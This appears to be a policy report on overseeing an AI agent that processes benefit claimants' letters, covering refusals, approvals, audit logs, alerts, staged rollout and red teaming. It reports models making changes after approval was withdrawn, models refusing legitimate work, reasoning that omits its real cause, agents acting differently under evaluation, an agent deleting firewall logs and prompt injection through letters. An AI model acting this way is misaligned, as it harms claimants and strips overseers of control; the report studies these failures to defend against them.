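The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules, ranks OpenAI's instructions above those of the organisation that deploys the model, and that organisation's above the user's. It prohibits using the models for persecution or mass surveillance, and an agency's instructions can't override that prohibition.

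The objection to all this is that a private company's policy could block an instruction that a parliament has authorised, which would give the company a small veto over public administration that nobody voted to give it. The head of a benefits agency answers to ministers, courts and voters, while a supplier answers mainly to its owners and customers, possibly in another country. The supplier can also change its rules between one model and the next.

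The model also lacks the information to judge well, since it has only a few pages of text and no way to check with the legal department. Suppose a new pension treaty entitles citizens of one country to higher payments, and the agency needs a list of them so it can write to them. That request has the same wording as the abusive one. SudoBench's models often refused legitimate work because the data looked sensitive, so a model might well refuse to produce the treaty list. It might also produce the abusive list if the request came with a plausible cover story.

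Both companies limit what a model should do when it objects. Anthropic wants Claude to raise concerns or openly decline, and to rule out sabotage, deception and, for now, reporting people to outsiders without authorisation. OpenAI's rules similarly bar its models from appointing themselves enforcers of law or morality. These limits partly answer the objection, because an official can still get the work done another way if a model openly declines. They are less adequate once the agency has no staff left who could do the work, because declining then amounts to a veto.

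The check is also limited. An agency set on abuse could switch to a model without these rules, write an ordinary export program, or ask for claimants one at a time so that no single request looks alarming. Refusal mainly makes abuse harder and creates a record.

The agency should therefore not depend on the supplier's conscience or on one official's. It can require a written legal basis for any bulk list and approval from two officials in different parts of the organisation, and it can run the export outside the agent. If the model declines an order, the application should stop the task, record the reason and send the case to someone who doesn't report to whoever gave the order. That person can overrule the objection, but then an official produces the list under her own name. For this to work, the supplier has to publish its rules and warn the agency before changing them. People will still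 disagree about whether the model should refuse or whether refusing is presumptuous, and better tests of models won't settle this because their views depend on how much they trust the courts and auditors.

### What a human check costs

Reviewing all 1,200 changes at two minutes each would take 40 hours a day, or a full day's work for five caseworkers. Doing the work by hand would take 200 hours under the earlier assumption, so the agent would still save time, but it is unclear whether anyone could do the reviewing well.

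| What caseworkers review | Reviews a day | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Every change | 1,200 | 40 hours |
| Bank changes only | 60 | 2 hours |
| Bank changes, plus 20 of every 200 address changes | 180 | 6 hours |

The two hours for bank changes cover reading the file and deciding. Calling each claimant on a number the agency already had would add five hours, at five minutes each, but the total would still be much less than the time needed to review everything. The agent can prepare these cases, but the caseworker should enter the new account with her own login, because the agent doesn't have permission to change accounts.

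Checking the sampled address changes only helps to catch repeated errors. No person decides the other 180 changes in each batch, and the ICO says ad hoc spot checks aren't enough where the law expects human involvement in each decision.

### When approval becomes a habit

A caseworker who reviews 240 changes a day soon learns that the agent is nearly always right. If it gets 2% wrong, she will see about five errors a day, and it would be natural for her to start approving changes without checking them. Across the agency, 24 of the day's changes would be wrong. If reviewers caught half, the other 12 would go through with a caseworker's approval, and an investigator would probably blame the caseworker before the agent.

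In the UK, habitual approval can also change a decision's legal status. The ICO counts a reviewer as meaningful human involvement only if she has real authority to alter the decision, understands the system's limits, considers the relevant data and acts before the decision takes effect. If she approves everything unread, the decision is solely automated, even if reviewing it is formally her job. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

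The agency can test its reviewers by mixing in cases with known errors, such as an account number with two digits swapped, and counting how many they catch. Software must discard these test cases before they reach a claimant's record. Four test cases a day would give about 80 results a month, enough to notice if reviewers catch only half. If they do, the agency should first give each reviewer fewer cases, since telling tired people to concentrate rarely helps for long.

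A good review screen makes the decision possible in two minutes without hiding what matters. For a bank change, the caseworker needs:

- the image of the letter itself, because a summary by the agent repeats whatever the agent misread
- the old and new account numbers side by side, and how long the agency has used the old one
- any other recent change, especially a new address or phone number
- the date and amount of the next payment
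- the exact change that the record system will make if she agrees
- buttons to approve, correct, reject or contact the claimant, with none selected in advance

She could also type the last four digits of the new account number from the letter before the screen shows the agent's version. That takes a few seconds, and she can't do it without looking at the letter.

### Between approval and execution

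Suppose Dana approves a change to a claimant's bank details at ten, and the system is due to apply it at three. At noon, the claimant phones to say that she never wrote the letter requesting the change, and a colleague withdraws the approval. If the agent read the approval at ten and nothing checks it again before three, the money goes to the thief, and the log still lists the change as approved by Dana.

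Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 published security flaws in how three agent products handled approvals, all since fixed. In five, an approval remained valid after something it depended on had changed. For example, a user approved a script, somebody rewrote it, and the agent ran the new version. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did. Some products showed the user only part of a command and then ran all of it, so the user couldn't catch anything harmful in the hidden part.

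He also gave agents three tasks from an existing customer service benchmark, including an address change, and withdrew permission just before the first change to the database. Four of the five models went ahead in all three tasks. They received full marks because the benchmark's scorer compares only the final database with the expected one.

In a larger experiment, the models had instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Under each of three arrangements, each model did 36 runs in which something changed partway through.

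| Model | Unauthorised changes with no signal | With a notice of the change | With a tool for checking the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider blocked some runs. The first column is partly unfair, since in many runs the model had no way to discover the change. But a model could have found 14 of the 36 changes by rereading the data, and GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 of those cases and Gemma in 13. The stronger models almost always obeyed a notice, but most models rarely checked for changes without one.

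Santos-Grueiro proposes a rule called commit-time authorization: the system that makes a change must confirm, in the same indivisible step as the change, that a complete approval still covers it. For Dana's case, the record system would check five things:

1. Her approval still stands and names this change.
2. The facts she relied on are the same, such as the current account and the absence of a fraud warning.
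3. Any step she required, such as a call to the claimant, is complete.
4. The account number and claimant in the request match those she approved.
5. The case is still open.

All five have to belong to the same approval. Suppose Dana approves the change on Monday. On Tuesday the claimant's record changes, and Sam approves the same request against the new version, then withdraws his approval. Software that checked separately for a live approval and for an approval that matches the current record would find Dana's for the first check and Sam's for the second, and would make a change that nobody now approves.

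In the experiments, services with this check made no unauthorised changes, which follows from the design because the service and the scorer applied the same rule. The extra checking typically took less than a thousandth of a second. The guarantee fails if the agency forgets to list a relevant fact, or if another program can change the record without passing through the check. When approvals and records are on separate systems, the approval system can issue a single-use permission that expires, but if the approval is withdrawn, the permission may still work until then. The agency should therefore make permissions for bank changes expire quickly.

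Officials can't assume that software with an approval button works this way. Santos-Grueiro found that the approval component of LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, doesn't reread the approval or the outside facts when the action runs, and neither does the OpenHands kit. OpenAI's kit ties a decision to one call and its values, which deals with the fourth check but not the others. An official can find out whether a product rereads the approval by asking the supplier to approve a test change, withdraw the approval and then let the agent continue.

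A person also needs to follow up on a late refusal. Where a legitimate way forward remained, such as renewing an out-of-date condition, GPT-5.6 Sol found it in 30 of 42 cases and Sonnet in 16. In the rest, the claimant's request would have stalled, so every refused change should go back to a caseworker's queue.

### The harm of asking too often

Each question the agent asks makes someone wait. If it passes 120 letters a day to caseworkers who can deal with 100, the backlog grows by 20 a day. After 50 working days it reaches 1,000 letters, and a new letter waits two working weeks. If that letter comes from a claimant whose old bank account has closed, her next payment may bounce and leave her without money for rent while her letter waits behind others about unclear house numbers.

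The agency should therefore sort the queue by the date of the next payment and by what the claimant could lose, and use the age of the letter only to break ties. If each request in a letter has its own case, the agent can change a claimant's address today while a caseworker looks for her missing payment. But requests for a new address and a new account in the same letter should stay together, and one phone call can settle both.

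A deadline for each question helps only if there is a sensible rule for what happens when it passes. If overdue requests were approved automatically, a thief could succeed by sending letters when the office is busy. Rejecting them automatically would punish claimants for the agency's delay. An overdue case should go to a supervisor, and payments should continue to the old account if it is still open. If that account has closed, the agency needs another way to pay the claimant, such as a voucher she can collect in person with identification.

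Caseworkers' answers show which questions the agent doesn't need to ask. If they approve 98 of 100 unclear house numbers after checking the same national address list, ordinary software can check the list, and the agent can stop asking. The same approval rate for changes to bank details would be a weaker reason to stop, because each of the two fraudulent requests could deprive a claimant of her income, and the thieves who sent them would notice that caseworkers had stopped checking.

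## Keeping records of what the agent did

To find out which questions the agent doesn't need to ask, the agency has to record each question, the caseworker's answer and what the agent did next. A claimant whose post has gone missing, an auditor or a court may also need this record. For every action, the audit log should show who asked for it, which agent and model version carried it out, which permission the agent used, whose record it acted on, what changed, what the policy check decided and who approved the action.

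### A complete entry

This is how the entry for one address change would look to an authorised investigator:

```
entry          60418
time           11 November 2026, 10:02:41
action         change address: done
asked by       letter L-20931, in the claimant's name, sender not verified
agent          letters-agent, run 77120
model          supplier's version 4.2, agency instructions 31
permission     P-55013: change address once, case 8841, expires 10:17
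record         claimant 3306172, version 6 to 7
before         18 Quay Street
after          9 Mill Lane
policy check   allowed, rule set 18
approved by    no individual; standing rule 12, K. Osei, head of claims
previous code  a41f...
this code      07c9...
```

The entry explicitly records that no caseworker looked at this change. If the "approved by" field were blank, an investigator couldn't tell whether nobody had approved the change or the software had failed to record the approval.

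No single system has all this information. The record system doesn't receive the letter, the token service holds only the permission, and the application can identify the model it called. Each system writes its own entries, and the run number connects them. Without a shared number, the agency would have the fragmented logs that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about, in which nobody can follow a decision from one component to the next.

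### Tracing a wrong address

The change in that entry is wrong. On 20 November the claimant phones because her post hasn't arrived. She lives in flat 4 at 9 Mill Lane, and she wrote her address as "4/9 Mill Lane". An investigator looks up run 77120 and finds six entries:

| Time | Program and version | What it did | Address it passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:58:12 | Scanner 3.1 | Turned the letter into text | 4/9 Mill Lane |
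| 10:02:06 | Model 4.2 | Filled in the form | 4/9 Mill Lane |
| 10:02:10 | Matching program 2.0 | Found one claimant and opened the case | 4/9 Mill Lane |
| 10:02:33 | Address checker 7.0 | Looked up the national address list | 9 Mill Lane |
| 10:02:38 | Policy check, rule set 18 | Allowed the change | 9 Mill Lane |
| 10:02:41 | Record system | Changed the record | 9 Mill Lane |

The model copied the address correctly, but the address checker dropped the flat number. Version 7.0 of the checker, which the agency installed on 9 November, misreads flat numbers written with a slash. The investigator can now search for every change since that date in which the checker received an address with a slash and returned one without it. Suppose she finds 12 among about 12,000 changes made in ten working days. Caseworkers had compared 20 of every 200 changes with the letters, but there was a 28% chance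 that their samples contained none of the 12.

Without the log's last column, the investigator would know that the record was wrong, but not whether the scanner, the model or the checker had lost the flat number. She might well blame the model and leave the real fault in place. To find the other 11 people, caseworkers would have to compare 12,000 letters with the records, which would take 400 hours at two minutes each. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that an agent can act differently on identical prompts, so running the letter through the system again might not show which component had failed.

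Other gaps cause different problems:

| Missing field | What the investigator can't recover |
|---|---|
| Before | The address to restore |
| Model version | Which other cases the same version handled |
| Letter number | Whether the address came from the claimant's letter or from something else |
| Permission | Whether the agent used the permission for this case or one left over from another |
| Policy check | Whether the check allowed the call or never ran |
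| Approved by | Whether a person saw the change before it took effect |

### What the model's own explanation is worth

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the agency can log that text too. In run 77120, it might show that the model interpreted the letter as an ordinary report of a move. That is a useful lead, but the model generates its reasoning in the same way as the rest of its output, and the text can sound plausible while omitting the main cause of the result. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers added hints to questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that is now out of date. When the model used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Some suppliers also return only a summary of the reasoning, so the log should record whether it holds the full text or a summary.

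An explanation the model gives afterwards is weaker evidence, because if the investigator asked it on 20 November why it had left out the flat number, it might well produce an apology and a reason even though it had copied the number correctly.

The agency can compare the model's explanations with its actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend software that flags differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour. If the model writes that it will check one claimant's address but its next request is for someone else's, a person should look at the case. Booth and colleagues asked in their concept paper how agents could log both their actions and their intent in a tamper-proof way. A protected log can prove what the model wrote about its intent, but not that it was accurate.

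### Protecting the log

An agent that can edit its own log can destroy the evidence of a mistake or an attack. In a hypothetical scenario from the joint guidance, a malicious insider tells an agent to install a security patch on every device and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore advise organisations to give agents no write access to logs and to require a person's approval before any log entries are deleted.

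At the benefits agency, none of the model's operations should access the log. The record system and the application write the entries through a service that accepts new entries but can't alter old ones. The record system should also write its entry in the same step as the change, and refuse the change if it can't write the entry. A full disk would then stop the agent, but a short delay does less harm than changes nobody can trace.

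Staff who run the log could still edit it, so the agency can chain the entries together with a hash function, like the one that protects a macaroon's caveats but without a secret key. Nobody can feasibly find a different text that gives the same code. Each code covers the new entry and the code before it:

```
h1 = HASH(entry 1)
h2 = HASH(entry 2 + h1)
h3 = HASH(entry 3 + h2)
```

If an administrator alters entry 2, its code no longer matches h2, and if she replaces h2, h3 no longer matches either. But if she controls the whole log, she can recalculate every later code and leave a chain that looks intact. To guard against this, the agency can send the latest code every ten minutes to a separate body, such as the national audit office. The administrator can't change that copy, so she can alter without detection only the entries logged since the last code was sent, which is about 25 address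 changes at the agent's normal pace. The separate body should also hold an encrypted copy of the entries, because a code can show that an entry was changed but can't restore it.

The chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that every action has an entry. The agency should therefore count the changed records each night and compare the total with the log. If 1,200 addresses changed and the log contains 1,199 changes, at least one change wasn't logged.

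### What claimants can see

A claimant may recognise a wrong entry faster than any auditor because she knows, for example, whether she has moved. Estonia's data tracker, on the state portal since 2017, shows people who has viewed their data in government databases, when and for what purpose. Joining has been voluntary, and only 22 of more than 300 databases have joined. Tähismaa (2026) reports in *Andmejälgija muutub kõigile riigiasutustele kohustuslikuks* that on 26 November 2026 the government approved a bill that would make the tracker compulsory, with a final deadline at the end of 2030. Parliament still has to pass the bill.

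Liisa Pakosta, the minister responsible, said the tracker had helped identify several cases of misuse and a cyberattack, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale* reports that the tracker also revealed that many institutions' systems automatically requested more data than they needed. For instance, people could see that a doctor had accessed their data when they hadn't had an appointment for some time. The benefits agency's agent could confuse people in the same way if it opened their records while searching for someone else.

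In October 2026, Estonia's justice ministry suspended the police and the security service from using a register that gives automated access to bank data, because they had missed a deadline to link their systems to the tracker (Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register* (2026)).

The records people can see are still incomplete. The University of Tartu's *Tracking personal data usage in Estonian information systems*, an outline for a research project, lists several possible gaps. The tracker doesn't show exactly which data fields somebody requested, or whether the request came from a particular employee or a system. A search for a person's digital prescriptions leaves no entry if they have none. A benefits agency should log searches that find nothing, because an AI agent looking for a hidden claimant may make many of them before it succeeds.

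The Tartu outline also lists the reason for a query as missing, while the Bennett School (2020) describes a list that includes the reason. Each may be right about a different database, because each database's owner has to build its own connection, according to the Information System Authority's *Data tracker*.

Estonian officials have also disagreed about which body should report a query. The new bill gives this task to the body that requested the data, because it knows the purpose. The national health insurer, Tervisekassa, pointed out in *Tähelepanekud eelnõu osas* (2026) that the body that supplied the data currently reports the query. The current arrangement has an advantage when an agent makes the query, because a hijacked agent's own system might fail to report it, but the supplying body's database would still have a record. A July draft of the bill, *Avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise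 ja sellega seonduvalt teiste seaduste muutmise seadus* (2026), allowed the supplying body to send an entry as well as the requesting body. It had a field for the name of any person who makes a query, but none for a software agent.

The US Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to keep an account of each disclosure from a person's record, and the person can ask to see that account.

| | Estonia's data tracker | US accounting of disclosures |
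|---|---|---|
| How a person sees it | Signs in to the state portal or app | Asks the agency |
| What it shows | Who looked, when and for what purpose | The date, nature and purpose of each disclosure, and who received the data |
| What it omits | The exact fields, and confidential investigations until they end | Use by the agency's own staff, releases under freedom of information law, and disclosures requested by law enforcement |
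| How far back it goes | Three years under the bill | At least five years, or as long as the record exists if that is longer |

The American account wouldn't show the claimant that the benefits agency's own agent had opened her record, because it leaves out an agency's internal use. Estonia's tracker might not show it either. RmIT, the finance ministry's IT centre, argued in *Arvamuse avaldamine avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seaduse väljatöötamiskavatsusele* (2025) that the tracker should cover access by agencies' own officials as well as queries over X-Road, the network through which Estonian databases exchange data.

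The benefits agency could fill this gap with its own page, where the claimant would read: "11 November: our letters agent changed your address after we received a letter." The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that people are generally entitled to know when and why an organisation consulted their data, but not which employee did it. That exception protects employees, so it gives the agency no reason to hide that an AI agent was involved. The page should leave out the address itself, because a violent former partner may still know the claimant's password.

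### Logs copy the data they protect

A full log is itself a sensitive database. At 1,200 changes a day, with an old and a new address in each entry, the agency's log would collect about 600,000 addresses in a year of 250 working days. If the log also held the model's full context, it would include claimants' letters and anything they had written about illness, debt or a marriage. A dishonest caseworker who can't open a protected record might find the address in the log instead.

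The agency can reduce the risk by splitting each entry. The main log holds the claimant number, times, versions and decisions, while a separate encrypted store holds the addresses. An investigator needs a case number and a second person's approval to open the store, and the system logs her access too. The letter stays in the case file, and the log only links to it.

Splitting entries also makes deletion possible. Removing an old entry from the chain would look like tampering, so the entry can instead contain a hash of the address combined with a random number, with both kept in the store. The agency can later delete the address and the number from the store and leave the chain intact. Without the random number, anyone with the log could hash every address in the country and look for a match.

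On long tasks, the agency should also save storage by logging only what is new at each step. The application sends the whole context to the model every time, so if each of 100 steps adds 5 kilobytes, logging the full context at every step takes about 25 megabytes. Logging only the additions takes half a megabyte and loses nothing, provided the agency can put them back in order.

### How long to keep them

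The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Both the supplier and the organisation using the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that these duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for systems that assess eligibility for public benefits. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that the postponement became law when Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 took effect on 27 July 2026. An agent that only records new addresses may not count as high-risk, but one that changes rent support is much more likely to.

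Six months is too short for the benefits agency, because a claimant who gets only one letter a year from it might not discover a wrong address until after the evidence had been deleted. But EU and UK data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, so the agency can't lawfully keep it forever. The agency could keep the addresses in the separate store for 15 months, which covers the annual letter and three months to complain, and the rest of each entry for five years. It should suspend deletion for any case in dispute. A US federal agency would also have to keep its account of disclosures for the longer period the Privacy Act requires.

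### Which patterns should raise an alert

Investigators use the log after something has gone wrong, but software can also watch it as the agent works. The Australian Government standard requires continuous monitoring and suggests alerts for heavy processor use and delays. Those would reveal a runaway loop, but an agent recording false addresses at its normal pace wouldn't set them off. The benefits agency needs rules about claimants as well:

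| Pattern | What it may mean | Who looks, and when |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requests an export or a bank change | A hostile letter, or a search for a way round a refusal | Duty officer, at once |
| A record changes with no log entry | Tampering, or a fault in the logging | Duty officer, at once |
| No entries for five minutes in working hours, when about 12 letters are normal | The agent or the log has stopped | Duty officer, at once |
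| Someone asks for a new bank account within 14 days of an address change | A thief working in two steps | Caseworker, before the account changes |
| Four claimants from different old addresses move to one new address within a month | One forger collecting other people's post | Fraud team, the same day |
| More people than usual reply that they haven't moved | Forged letters are getting through | Fraud team, the same day |
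| A caseworker opens address cases with no letter behind them | An insider looking people up | Someone outside her team, the same day |

Most of the rules that call for an immediate response cover events that should never happen in ordinary work, so false alarms should be rare. Other blocked requests are harder to interpret, because models sometimes try to call tools they don't have even when there is no attack. The agency can count these requests and alert someone only if one run produces several.

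Rules that flag suspicious letters are harder to manage, because fraud is rare. Suppose two of the day's 1,200 letters are forged, and a program flags 90% of forged letters and 1% of genuine ones. It will raise about 14 alerts a day, 12 of them false. At ten minutes each, checking them takes a little over two hours. If the program flags 5% of genuine letters instead, checking the 60 false alerts takes ten hours, and only about one alert in 34 is real, so staff would soon learn to dismiss them.

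Better rules can reduce the number of alerts. The rule in the table counts only people who come from different old addresses, because a couple moving together would otherwise look like two forged letters naming the same address. A new hostel or care home would still trigger the rule, so the agency can keep a list of exceptions that expire after a year. If one hostile letter causes 200 blocked requests, the duty officer should get one alert with a count of 200. Thresholds should allow for known peaks, such as the September rush of new tenancies.

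The agency might also use an AI model to read the log and pick out what matters, since the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend combining human review with automated analysis. But if the log quotes letters, a hostile instruction in one of them can reach that model too. The model should therefore have no tools and be unable to close alerts. A fixed program should send the most serious alerts straight to the duty officer, so that an instruction in a letter can't block them by manipulating the model.

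## Testing before launch and widening permissions in stages

Logs and alerts reveal an agent's mistakes after they have reached a claimant's record, and sometimes after she has lost post or money. By testing before launch, the agency can find many faults while a wrong answer does no harm. It can then let the agent do a little more each time the results justify it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call this progressive deployment, in which the organisation expands the agent's access and autonomy in phases and withdraws some of them after failures.

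### Four stages for the letters agent

The thresholds below are examples. The agency should write down its own before it sees any results, because a team that has spent a year on an agent will be tempted to accept whatever score the agent gets.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Conditions for starting | Conditions for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Invented records | Anything its permission form allows, in a closed copy of the system | The copy has no link to real records, printers or email | Software blocks every forbidden call, no change reaches the wrong person in 3,000 invented letters, and staff have practised stopping the agent |
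| 2. Read-only | Read real letters and current addresses | The agency has a legal basis for testing on real data, and the token permits no changes | No wrong person in 3,000 real letters, and at most 2% of addresses wrong |
| 3. Proposals | Fill in changes that a caseworker checks and makes | Caseworkers have time for 240 proposals a day | The same limits over 3,000 more letters, and reviewers catch nine in ten planted errors |
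| 4. Limited changes | Make up to 200 ordinary address changes a day | A named official approves, and notices go to old addresses | Six weeks with no serious error and no rise in replies from people who haven't moved |

In the closed copy, testers can try cases that would be reckless to try on the live system, such as a letter with a planted instruction or two claimants who share a name and date of birth. But the letters testers invent tend to be tidier than those claimants write, so the agent also needs to be tested on real post.

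During the read-only stage, caseworkers handle the letters as usual without seeing the agent's answers, and software later compares their answers with the agent's. Where they differ, a second person should read the letter without knowing which answer came from the agent, because caseworkers make mistakes too. Nobody can undo a disclosure, so the agent's permission needs to stay narrow even at this stage, with no general search.

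At two minutes each, reviewing 240 proposals takes one caseworker a full day, and reviewing 3,000 takes 12 or 13 working days. The last stage lasts longer because a claimant may not notice a wrong address until an expected letter doesn't arrive. Good results on addresses don't justify letting the agent change bank accounts, since none of these tests involved bank accounts.

### How many clean tests are enough?

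Suppose the agent handles 300 letters without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a clean run, called the 95% upper bound, would produce such a run only 5% of the time. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*pn*), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 letters.

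```
  300 clean letters:   3 / 300   = 1%     × 1,200 = 12 wrong changes a day
3,000 clean letters:   3 / 3,000 = 0.1%   × 1,200 = about 1 wrong change a day
```

The true rate may be much lower, but a test of that size can't show that. One failure in 3,000 letters raises the upper bound to about 0.16%, or two wrong changes a day. The agency expects some ordinary slips, such as wrong addresses. Sixty of these in 3,000 letters is a rate of 2%, with an upper bound of about 2.5%.

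The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that they represent the letters the agent will get. Three thousand letters generated from 30 templates may provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests, which would raise the bound to 10%. Running 300 letters ten times each shows how consistently the agent handles those letters, but not how it handles others. If the developers fix a fault and rerun the same letters until all of them pass, they have to restart the count with new letters.

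A random sample can easily miss rare kinds of letter. The faulty address checker in the last section spoiled about one change in 1,000, all in addresses with a slash in the flat number. A random sample of 300 letters has a 74% chance of containing no such address, and a sample of 3,000 still has a 5% chance.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, which would also make a test unrepresentative. The closed copy should therefore look as much like the live system as possible, and the agency should compare the agent's error rates in the two. A sharp rise in errors after the move to real letters could mean that the invented ones were too easy or that the model had detected the test, and either would be a reason to go back a stage.

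### Why ordinary tests don't measure attacks

The 3/*n* bound applies to letters that arrive more or less at random, but an attacker chooses what to send. Suppose one wording in a million makes the agent misbehave. The agency could test ordinary letters for years without seeing that wording, while an attacker who finds it can send it 50 times and succeed every time. The injection benchmarks showed that adding known hostile letters to the test helps little against new ones.

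The agency can learn more by testing the limits around the model separately from the model itself. To do this, it can replace the model with a short script that requests every forbidden operation, including requests for the wrong claimant, with an expired token, or after the case has closed. The policy check and the record system are fixed software and involve no sampling, so if they refuse a call once, they should refuse it every time. If any forbidden request succeeds, the agency has a fault to repair before launch.

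The agency should test the model by having people try to get past its defences, a practice known as red teaming. The testers should know how the defences work and have time to revise their attempts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest drawing many responses to the same prompt, because a model that refuses once may comply on a later attempt. The agency should record what each successful attack would have let the testers do. It should also record how much effort they spent, because finding nothing in two days doesn't rule out finding something with more time.

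Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has run a pilot, supervised by the state of Utah, in which an AI renews existing prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state judged that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users, but outside red teamers found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use.

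### Measures to read together

A single score can make a bad agent look good. Two versions of the letters agent might each be tested on the same 1,200 letters, 40 of which need a person's decision.

| Result | Cautious version | Eager version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary changes completed correctly | 840 | 1,150 |
| Ordinary letters wrongly sent to caseworkers | 320 | 10 |
| Difficult letters rightly sent to caseworkers | 38 | 10 |
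| Difficult letters wrongly processed | 2 | 30 |
| Caseworkers' time, at ten minutes a letter | 60 hours | 3 hours |

Neither the cautious version nor the eager one is ready. A team that counted only wrongful actions would pick the cautious version, while one that counted completed tasks or staff time would pick the eager one. The agency also needs to measure how long each claimant waits for a finished change, including time in a caseworker's queue, because the few seconds the model takes hardly matter to the claimant.

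The Australian Government standard requires agencies to measure how often AI agents complete their tasks, and to check whether the agents choose the right tool and fill in its values accurately. It suggests comparing results with a set of cases whose correct answers are known. Its testing criteria for agents don't mention wrongful refusals, so an agency would have to add a test for them.

Doctronic's pilot shows that this is practical. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information on the rest. They judged 31% of the referrals overcautious. The AI was therefore too ready to renew in six or seven of every 100 cases and too cautious in about nine.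 Utah's AI office welcomed the caution in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

Those scores depend on who marks the test. Agreement with the AI's renewals rose from 91% to 97% after a second physician's review, according to ICT Health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* With a pass mark of 95%, the AI would have failed before the second review and passed after it. If second reviewers look only at disagreements, the score can rise but not fall, so the benefits agency should have them recheck a sample of agreements as well.

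A low average error rate can also hide a group of claimants whom the agent serves badly. Suppose 60 of the day's letters come from people writing in a second language, and all 12 of the agent's errors that day are in those letters. The error rate is 20% for that group but 1% overall. To bring the upper bound on the group's error rate down to 1%, the agency needs 300 of its letters handled without error, which takes five working days. For a group that sends six letters a day, it takes ten weeks. In the Doctronic pilot, Utah left its measures of effects on particular patient populations until after the core safety figures. That order is risky for a benefits agency, because an agent that is safe on average can still repeatedly cut off the same people.

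### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026 a second company, Nolla Health, began a one-year pilot in Utah in which its AI can issue first prescriptions, not just renewals, for mild to moderate acne in adults. The system can select only from preapproved treatment pathways, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Before approving a pilot, Utah asks the applicant for a demonstration or closed test version for officials to attack, along with the cases the company used in its own red teaming, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*.

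Human review then loosens in three stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out from the company's announcement:

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
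| 3 | No number given | A 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | None given |

To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The state also requires that the AI has missed no "hard stop", a rule that blocks patients such as minors and pregnant women or escalates their cases, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. After a critical failure, data breach or severe adverse event, every prescription goes back to human review, and the company must report the incident within 24 hours.

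Even these small numbers of patients are usually enough to reveal common faults. If the AI harmed or misjudged one patient in 20, there would be a 99% chance of seeing at least one case among the first 100. The caps also limit how many people a fault can affect before somebody has to decide whether to continue, and the minimum periods allow some time for side effects to appear.

Small trials can't show that rare harm is absent. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. With 500 patients, that limit falls to 0.6%. The result from the first 100 also partly reflects the physicians' checks, because they can stop a bad prescription before anyone uses it. If the physicians agree with the AI in 95 of 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10%. At the benefits agency, 95% agreement would mean 60 disputed changes a day.

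The hard-stop test may be weaker than it looks. If only five of the first 100 patients should be blocked, and the AI blocks all five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%. Testers can easily add invented patients who should be blocked, just as the agency's closed copy should contain plenty of claimants in hiding. In the final stage, if five of a month's prescriptions are wrong and cause no complaint, a 10% sample has a 59% chance of missing all five.

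The company's chief medical adviser also told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that it had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and the company says clinicians agree with its recommendations more than 96% of the time. These figures are useful for assessing common faults, but they don't show how serious the disagreements were. The remaining cases could reflect a preference for one cream over another or a danger to patients.

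Utah has tightened one threshold of this kind. Doctronic could originally move to its second phase after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medications has to reach 250 separately, so an untested group can no longer advance because of another group's record. The benefits agency should likewise count ordinary moves, shared addresses and care homes separately.

### When permission should shrink again

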